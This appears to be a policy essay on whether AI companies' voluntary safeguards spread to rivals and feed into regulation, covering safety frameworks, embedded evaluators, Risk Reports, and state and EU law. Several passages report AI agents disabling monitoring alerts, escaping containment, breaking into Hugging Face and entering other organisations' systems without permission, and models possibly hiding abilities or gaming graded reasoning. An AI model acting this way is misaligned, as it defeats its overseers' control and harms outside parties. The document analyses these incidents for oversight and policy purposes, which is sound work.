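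OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed containment failures. Under Hand's reasoning, those failures would not excuse OpenAI, but they make it harder for the state to point to a competitor that got containment right.

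Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is legally closer to the tug case. It includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety and of collecting minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. If a rival's chatbot had effective parental controls, the state could cite them as evidence that OpenAI could have done better.

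In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that none of these companies has a reliable way to control its AI systems. If they are right, matching the most careful developer would not be enough. The nonprofits sued Anthropic despite its safeguards, and they quote its own warnings about catastrophe against it.

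### Do companies have reason to hide their safeguards?

A company might avoid developing a safeguard, or keep quiet about one, for fear that the law will make it compulsory. This fear seems misplaced if the company intends to keep the safeguard. It is already paying for the safeguard, so a rule that makes its rivals pay too removes a competitive disadvantage.

The fear makes more sense for an expensive experiment that the company may want to abandon. HSE lets companies withdraw from standards they set for themselves, which helps here. US negligence law is less reassuring, because a company that drops a safeguard leaves evidence that it knew about the precaution and could afford it. Someone hurt afterward could use that evidence in court, even if the company had good reasons for its decision.

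A company that publishes its safeguards' failures also risks having those reports used against it in a lawsuit. Boone notes that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own reports. In one, the company disclosed that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In another, it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer who read the complaint might advise another company to publish less.

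Yet Bonta also attacks OpenAI for saying too little. According to Xinhua, he alleges that it told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Silence is therefore risky too, at least once investigators ask questions. The safest course for a company may be to describe its failures honestly but promise as little as possible, which would protect it from claims of deception while giving regulators less to enforce.

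California's evidence code bars plaintiffs from using improvements that a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. This removes one reason for a developer to avoid such improvements, such as tightening containment after a model escapes.

Arbel points to a commercial reason for secrecy. A company that shares a safety breakthrough pays for the research, while its competitors get the results for free. If safety attracts customers, sharing also gives away an advantage. Arbel's remedies include tax credits for safety research and patent licenses at modest royalties, which would let others use an invention while its creator earned something from it. Volvo had no such help when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt from 1959, and it still went on to build one of the world's best-known car brands. Even so, federal law did not require seat belts in new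 American cars until 1968.

Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle in AI than it was for tugs or cars. Captains could see who had a radio, and anyone could look inside a Volvo. Outsiders can't see how a developer isolates its experiments or monitors its agents, so they can't ask other companies to match those practices unless the developer, an auditor or a regulator describes them.

### When the whole industry's standard is too low

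A standard copied from the most careful company is still weak if that company isn't careful enough. For example, if a regulator had made Anthropic's May 2025 security standard compulsory, some developers would have had to improve their security, but none would have had to protect its model weights from governments that specifically targeted it.

For industries where one accident could harm many people, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* treats good practice as the minimum and warns that for some hazards it may not exist or may cover too little. It notes that most guidance for onshore industries doesn't deal adequately with risks to the public. In such situations, HSE tells companies to review how accidents could happen, apply relevant good practice, and then look for further reasonably practicable measures. It also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a disaster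 is improbable. The same caution would suit AI developers, because their estimates of catastrophic risk are based on much less experience than those for a chemical plant.

The EU's definition of best practice is vulnerable to the same problem because it depends on what developers accept. If they all settle on an easy test, that test can become best practice. Asking for the state of the art lets regulators look beyond the industry's habits, including to academic research, but someone must still have developed a better method.

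Hand left the final decision to the courts. That works best when a judge can identify the missing precaution, as Hand could with a radio. The nonprofits suing the five AI companies have a harder case, because they argue that nobody yet has a reliable method of control. If they are right, a court would have to decide whether the companies may keep developing these systems at all, because ordering four of them to copy the most careful one would not fix the problem.

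## Do rivals copy safeguards?

Rivals can adopt a safeguard long before any court or regulator expects them to. In the three-company example, A's filter was worth far more if it made B and C more likely to add their own, so the value of a unilateral safeguard depends heavily on how often companies copy one another.

Two companies may add the same safeguard within weeks of each other because the same accident frightened both or because a government asked them to, so timing alone can't show whether one copied the other. Copying is more likely if the second company adopted details that the shared pressure didn't require, and less likely if it had started before the first announced anything.

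### How a norm spreads

Political scientists have studied a similar question about governments. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behavior, moves through three stages. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to adopt it. Many norms never get further, but if enough governments adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and "cascades", meaning that other governments follow even without pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

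Finnemore and Sikkink noted that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Some states matter more than others because the norm's purpose would be compromised without them, and these are called "critical" states. France and Britain, which both made landmines, backed a ban in mid-1997, and more than 120 governments supported the treaty that December, although the United States stayed out.

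A third of frontier developers is only a handful of companies, so which companies adopt a safeguard matters more than what proportion do. The landmine treaty could do a lot of good without the United States, but for a filter on weapons questions, adoption by every company with a comparably capable model is critical.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggested that excuses for breaking a norm are evidence that the norm exists, even before everyone obeys it. When the US government explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognized the norm it was breaking. By the same test, an AI company that skips a safeguard and feels no need to explain why is under little pressure from norms.

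### What would push a company to follow

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments follow norms partly to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. The people who run AI companies presumably have similar motives, along with some commercial ones.

Staff may be the most important source of pressure to copy a rival's safeguards. Finnemore and Sikkink pointed out that people learn values from their profession and bring them into the organizations they join. Safety researchers at one AI company know people at the others and can change jobs, so a company that falls behind on safeguards may find it harder to hire them.

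Customers probably put less pressure on AI companies to copy a rival's safeguards. A business might ask about safeguards before it signs a contract, but a filter that blocks help with weapons does little for an ordinary user. Concerns about reputation and liability matter when journalists, politicians or plaintiffs can point to a rival that does better.

However, outsiders mostly see announcements. A well-written policy can satisfy a journalist, and perhaps a customer, but a company's own engineers will know whether anyone follows it. Companies that face mainly external pressure therefore have an incentive to copy a rival's written policy and skimp on implementing it.

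### Safety frameworks after September 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy, which it announced partly to encourage other companies to introduce similar ones.

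The early followers look like imitators. They adopted Anthropic's basic design, in which capability thresholds trigger stronger protections, and nothing required them to. But METR, which had proposed the idea, was also promoting it to other developers.

Governments were also asking for such documents. Britain requested safety policies from the leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by a third summit in February 2025. Companies that published around that deadline, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, were keeping a promise to governments. Anthropic's example probably influenced the frameworks' contents more than the number of companies that wrote one. It may have increased that number indirectly, because officials could ask for something that already existed.

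The format of safety frameworks spread more widely than their substance. Several of the frameworks in METR's count lacked capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. A framework without either describes what a company does about risk but commits it to little.

Anthropic's promise was also weaker than many readers thought. Its first framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund concluded that all of the company's commitments had been conditional in principle.

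Rivals can also copy weaker commitments. When Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. Rivals had had less than a month to respond by then, so the lack of similar reports is weak evidence about whether they would eventually publish them.

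The same policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund urged other companies to promise the same. Two companies that both did so would each have to respond to the other's improvements, at least when they could see them. How often the promise applies depends largely on what counts as strong evidence, because companies publish far more about how their safeguards work than about how much harm those safeguards prevent.

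### Weapons classifiers after May 2025

There is much less evidence that Anthropic's classifiers spread to other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some companies had implemented bioweapon-related classifiers similar to its own. It didn't name the companies or say when they did so, and it had an interest in believing that they had followed its lead.

OpenAI had already added a monitor that screened conversations for biological and chemical threats when it released its o3 model in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI therefore can't have been copying those protections, though it could have learned from the paper on the classifier method that Anthropic's researchers had published earlier that year.

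More likely, both companies were responding to the same test results. Their models were getting better at biology, and each had a framework that called for stronger protections at around this point. If so, the frameworks may have had a delayed effect, since a company that copied the format in 2023 had given itself a reason to build a safeguard in 2025, whether or not anyone else did.

Anthropic had hoped to influence others more directly. It expected that evidence of a model crossing a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and those tests didn't settle whether the models could help someone make a weapon. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.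 The company conceded that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The fastest apparent case of copying is the use of embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within an AI company and examine how it trains, tests and uses its models. The practice built on several years of more limited access. METR's list of its evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, which it evaluated in partnership with their developers. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved more inside information and editorial independence than earlier projects. The practice had not spread to every developer. In 2025, METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen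 without the companies' involvement.

Then things moved quickly:

- In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.
- On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump.
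- In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.
- On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Three explanations fit these dates. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz treats Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI presented its November program as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The Hugging Face attack also gave both companies a reason to act. Apollo Research, one of the four groups OpenAI later chose, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

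The attack probably explains why companies wanted to do something, but it didn't determine what they did. They could have commissioned a one-time investigation or published more of their own data. Altman instead offered much the same access as Anthropic had shortly before, which makes his pledge one of the clearest examples of copying in the industry.

What OpenAI went on to provide was narrower, as the terms for its four assessors show.

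| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
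| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

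Apollo secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know what OpenAI wouldn't confirm.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for this kind of excuse. Critics now judge OpenAI by whether outsiders get employee-level access, and the company feels it has to answer them. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI copied the pledge within days, but may take much longer to provide the access.

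### What experiments show about leading by example

Nobody can rerun 2026 without Anthropic's pledge. Laboratory experiments allow that kind of comparison, although with students and small sums of money.

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), twelve groups of five people played a game that resembles pollution. Players could invest in a "public bad", a project that benefited the investor but harmed the whole group. Each group played ten rounds without a leader and ten with one, who invested first while the others watched. Followers put 13% less into the harmful project when the leader set a good example. The leaders benefited from this, but by less than they lost through their own restraint.

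*Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) describes a game in which five players have 20 tokens each. A token in the harmful project pays its owner 0.7 but costs every player, including the owner, 0.1. A token in the harmless project pays its owner 0.4. A leader who moves a token from the harmful project to the harmless one therefore loses 0.2 and saves the other four players a total of 0.4. Each player earns 4 if everyone puts all their tokens in the harmful project and 8 if everyone puts them all in the harmless one.

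Suppose that each of the four followers moves α tokens for every token the leader moves. Leading by example pays for itself when

4 × 0.1 × α ≥ 0.2, or α ≥ 0.5

The followers have to match at least half of the leader's sacrifice, and in the 2003 experiment the leaders didn't get enough in return.

The 2003 leaders were also unusual because they had been working with the experimenters, who told them to set very good examples, as *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) notes. The 2011 study instead picked leaders at random from the players in nineteen groups. Every group played one version in which restraint cost leaders the normal amount and another in which it cost them nothing.

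In the first ten rounds, leaders put an average of 10.6 tokens into the harmful project when restraint was free, compared with 14.8 when it was costly. Yet followers invested about the same in both versions, 15.2 and 15.5 tokens. Van der Heijden and Moxnes concluded that a given example has more influence when it costs the leader more. They also found signs that the influence fades over time. An AI company might therefore influence its rivals more with an expensive safeguard than with a cheap one, though the cheap one is easier for them to adopt.

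The wider evidence suggests that leading by example has a moderate effect. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined data from eleven studies with 369 groups, some with a leader and some without. In most of the games, people chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of what each player could give. Leaders gave about 60% of their money and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers. Leaders' contributions influenced followers less in larger groups.

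These results probably overstate how readily AI companies would copy a rival's safeguards. The players could see exactly what their leader had done, whereas a company can only see what its rival chooses to disclose. The followers also could not take the leader's customers, as a rival AI company could.

### When one country's restraint lets others relax

Another possibility is that rivals respond to a good example by doing less. The economist Michael Hoel built a model of this in 1991, for countries that share a pollution problem. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains the mechanism. Every country benefits from the total reduction in emissions, *q*, but pays only for its own reduction, *qᵢ*. A self-interested country keeps cutting until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

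*B*′(*q*) = *C*′(*qᵢ*)

If one country cuts more than this, the environment improves and further cuts become less valuable to everyone else. The others respond by cutting less. With two countries, each extra unit that the first one cuts changes the second one's reduction by

*B*″ / (*C*″ − *B*″)

Here *B*″, a negative number, measures how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls, and *C*″ measures how quickly their cost rises. If *B*″ is −1 and *C*″ is 1, the result is −½. If the first country then cuts an extra 10 units, the second cuts 5 units less, so total emissions fall by only 5 units.

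The result always lies between −1 and 0, so emissions still fall as long as the countries act independently. If they negotiate, the first country's restraint can leave total emissions higher or lower, according to van der Heijden and Moxnes's summary of Hoel's finding in their 2000 report. The early cut changes what each country could expect if the talks failed, which affects the agreement they reach. Hoel concluded that it might not be sensible for environmental groups to press their governments for unilateral cuts.

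He deliberately left out the chance that other countries would follow a good example. Brandt added a reason why they might. If reducing emissions costs about the same everywhere, and one country has discovered that it is cheap, other countries can infer this from that country's large voluntary cut. They may then cut more themselves. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they showed that classifiers could run at little cost.

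Brandt also pointed out that the country most likely to go first is the one with the highest hopes for how others will respond, so it will probably be disappointed. The same may be true of AI companies. If several consider a costly safeguard and the one most optimistic about influencing the others adopts it, that company has probably overestimated its influence.

Hoel's mechanism seems to fit weapons filters poorly, because a company's filter prevents the most misuse when all the other companies already have one. It more plausibly applies to risks to the industry's reputation. If one company's care makes a scandal less likely, its rivals get part of the benefit and have a little less reason to be careful.

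### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defense. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal and could manage without germ weapons, so the sacrifice was fairly small.

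A treaty soon followed Nixon's decision. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. It accepted a separate agreement in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. Nixon's decision was not the only cause, but negotiators would have found it much harder to ban a weapon that the United States was still producing.

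The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own program. Within about two years of signing, it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that developed biological weapons. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Ken Alibek, a former senior figure in Biopreparat, later wrote that the Soviets hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work. They were unlikely to follow an example they thought was fake. The treaty didn't provide for routine inspections, so it gave neither side a way to check.

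The norm still had some force. The Soviet government hid its program and lied about the anthrax leak, which it would have had less reason to do if biological weapons had been considered acceptable. But concealment allowed the program to continue for two decades. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the program until 1992.

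## Does voluntary adoption help or delay regulation?

A law can let officials inspect AI developers, a power nobody had over Soviet laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention. It also binds companies that a rival's example would not persuade. If one company's safeguard makes a good law more likely, that effect could matter more than whether competitors copy the safeguard. But the safeguard could also convince people that no law is needed.

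### Why lawmakers start from existing practice

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023, wanted them to be a testbed for regulation. He expected lawmakers to find a precaution easier to require if many developers had already adopted it or publicly agreed that it mattered. By 2026 he thought experience had partly borne this out. The officials he dealt with cared a great deal about whether companies could adopt a safety practice without unduly slowing the industry, and a company that already follows the practice can show them that this is possible. He added that this might not stay true if the political climate changed.

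In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that a voluntary trial also helps lawmakers avoid mistakes, since rules for a new technology can backfire. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. He thinks aviation did better, because airlines first agreed on safety practices through industry associations and federal regulators later built on them.

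Two California bills provide a rough test of the argument. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, pay for annual audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most already had such a framework. This fits Karnofsky's account, but SB 53 also required much less of the companies, so it might have passed even if none of them had written a framework.

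Companies tend to volunteer for measures they don't mind much, so a legislature that waits for voluntary adoption will mostly end up requiring those measures. Karnofsky now places more of his hope in companies taking precautions that don't slow them down, which regulators could then make compulsory one by one. Anthropic's framework still lists more demanding measures that the company recommends for the whole industry, in case lawmakers become willing to impose them.

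### What a regulator can learn from a safeguard in use

Regulators know much less about AI models than the companies that make them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the details of training and safety testing are either trade secrets or in the heads of insiders, and that government salaries and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. A company that runs a safeguard and publishes the results gives regulators some of the information they lack.

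The most useful evidence from voluntary adoption is probably how much computing power the safeguards need. A legislator who hears that weapons filters would cripple the industry can point to how little Anthropic's now need, and one who wants to require constant monitoring of AI agents should know that OpenAI's version needed far more. Failure rates help an agency decide how strict to be. For example, it could require roughly the performance of Anthropic's final classifier system, knowing that this is achievable. The agency would still need its own test, since Anthropic chose the questions and decided what counted as a serious weakness.

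Incident reports can show a regulator where safeguards fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude had access to the real internet because of a configuration error. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A regulator could reasonably conclude that someone other than a test's builder should check that the test is cut off from the internet.

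Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, when staff gathering material that METR had requested came across a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had selected and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's request, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for longer.

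Companies also interpret their own incidents for lawmakers, and they have a stake in the interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that Claude had bad goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

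Outside evaluators can give lawmakers a second opinion. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### What outsiders learned from Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the fullest voluntary disclosures of this kind. The company plans to publish one every three to six months, with redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

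The misalignment section divides the argument that risk is low into numbered claims, so a critic can say which one fails. It also describes how Anthropic monitors Claude inside the company and lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, models might be hiding stronger abilities, or recognizing tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

The report also contains admissions that an outsider could hardly have discovered, several of which Mowshowitz picks out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading quite a lot. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well, and monitors rely on that reasoning to detect what the model is doing.

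METR's reviews show how weak the evidence behind a reassuring conclusion can be. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

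METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's report would therefore have reached the right answer for bad reasons, and might have trusted the same method again for a more capable model.

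The August report's section on misalignment got a similar verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

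After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions made the company look better on this point, whatever the reason for them. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

Redaction was a much bigger obstacle when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator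 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might make the race more dangerous, but the same explanation would also be convenient for a company protecting commercial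 secrets.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share details in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to reproduce it. Publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge the quality of an evaluator's work.

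Some critics don't trust the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also argues that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

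METR's reviews are harsher than one would expect from a captured evaluator, but METR still lacks authority, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR calls its evidence inadequate. A government agency could demand the unredacted report and act on it, which would also address much of the worry about helping competitors. SB 53 is a small step in this direction, because it lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security but requires them to keep the full versions for five years.

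### When the tests are inconclusive

Lawmakers can see what a safeguard costs once it is in use, but they also need a reason to require it. Anthropic conceded that the ambiguous results of its biology tests did not give them a strong one.

Uncertainty about a danger can be enough reason for a company to protect its own product, as it was for Anthropic in May 2025, but a legislature that wants proof before imposing costs on an industry will wait.

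Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth over safety. If safety had been a higher political priority, the same ambiguous test results might have been enough to prompt government action. Accidents may also prompt action where tests could not, since the Senate held its hearing on AI agents only about two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Karnofsky noticed that the threat of a pause can also distort evidence. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, staff constantly had to argue either that a model was below a threshold or that its protections were good enough, because the alternative was a pause that he thought would be bad for the company and the world. He expected Risk Reports to be more honest because a bad finding would no longer have such drastic consequences. If he is right, a law that automatically halts a company's work when it reports high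 risk gives the company a strong reason to report low risk, so regulators would need measurements that the company doesn't control.

### What the new rules took from voluntary practice

Karnofsky considered the requirement to have a safety framework a substantial part of the most promising regulation so far. The table compares that requirement with the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in September 2026.

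| Rule | Practice it took up | Binding? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Published documents, incident reports and compliance with the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | The same | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
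| EU Code of Practice (published July 2025) | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | Companies choose whether to sign, but the law behind it is binding | Documents, testing, safeguards and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Internal safety teams and outside evaluation | No | Staff, auditors and internal controls |

SB 53 makes a large developer's promises legally binding, since the developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can make compliance easier by promising less.

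Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework addresses the legal requirements. Calvin complained that the framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Making a voluntary practice compulsory may therefore have given companies a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable version.

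In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than California's law by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Again, the final law imposed a duty that companies had largely taken on already, but not a stricter one.

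Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances. Others replied that the EU Code already does. Under its Measure 4.2, signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. On a plain reading, a company that finds the risks unacceptable has to stop.

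The disagreement is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each company sets and justifies its own criteria, so a company with a relaxed view of risk could set a limit it never expects to reach. But the AI Office can challenge those criteria, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Code is also fairly specific about preventing the theft of model weights. It lists security measures, and a company that omits one must achieve the same objective in another way.

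Karnofsky's claim therefore seems too strong as a description of the Code's text. He could still be right about its effects, because the duty to stop is only as strict as the AI Office makes it. That duty and the Code's "state of the art" standard for testing give European officials more to enforce than officials in California or New York have.

The White House Accord has less legal force than California's law, but it moved faster. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That is about three months after the signing, whereas California took two years to require safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. The companies have to hire their auditors a month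 before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

### Can voluntary action keep a law from passing?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies could use voluntary restraint to prevent regulation. In the model, companies first decide how much to cut their pollution. Citizens then decide whether to organize a campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, citizens and companies both try to influence what the law says.

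A simplified version shows the logic. Let *R* be what the law would be worth to citizens, *V* what the companies' voluntary measures are worth to them, and *K* the cost of a campaign. Citizens campaign only if

*R* − *V* > *K*

Suppose the law would be worth 100 to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them 30. If the companies do nothing, citizens campaign and gain a net 70. If the companies volunteer measures worth 70, citizens have nothing to gain from campaigning, and the companies avoid the law's remaining requirements.

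In this example the citizens lose nothing, because they get 70 either way. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. They also found evidence that pressure produces restraint, in that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

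In the example, citizens know what the voluntary measures are worth. If they instead mistook measures worth 20 for measures worth 70, they would call off a campaign that would have left them 50 better off. METR's trouble with the Risk Reports suggests this mistake is a serious danger with AI, since even specialists with inside access struggle to say how well a safeguard works.

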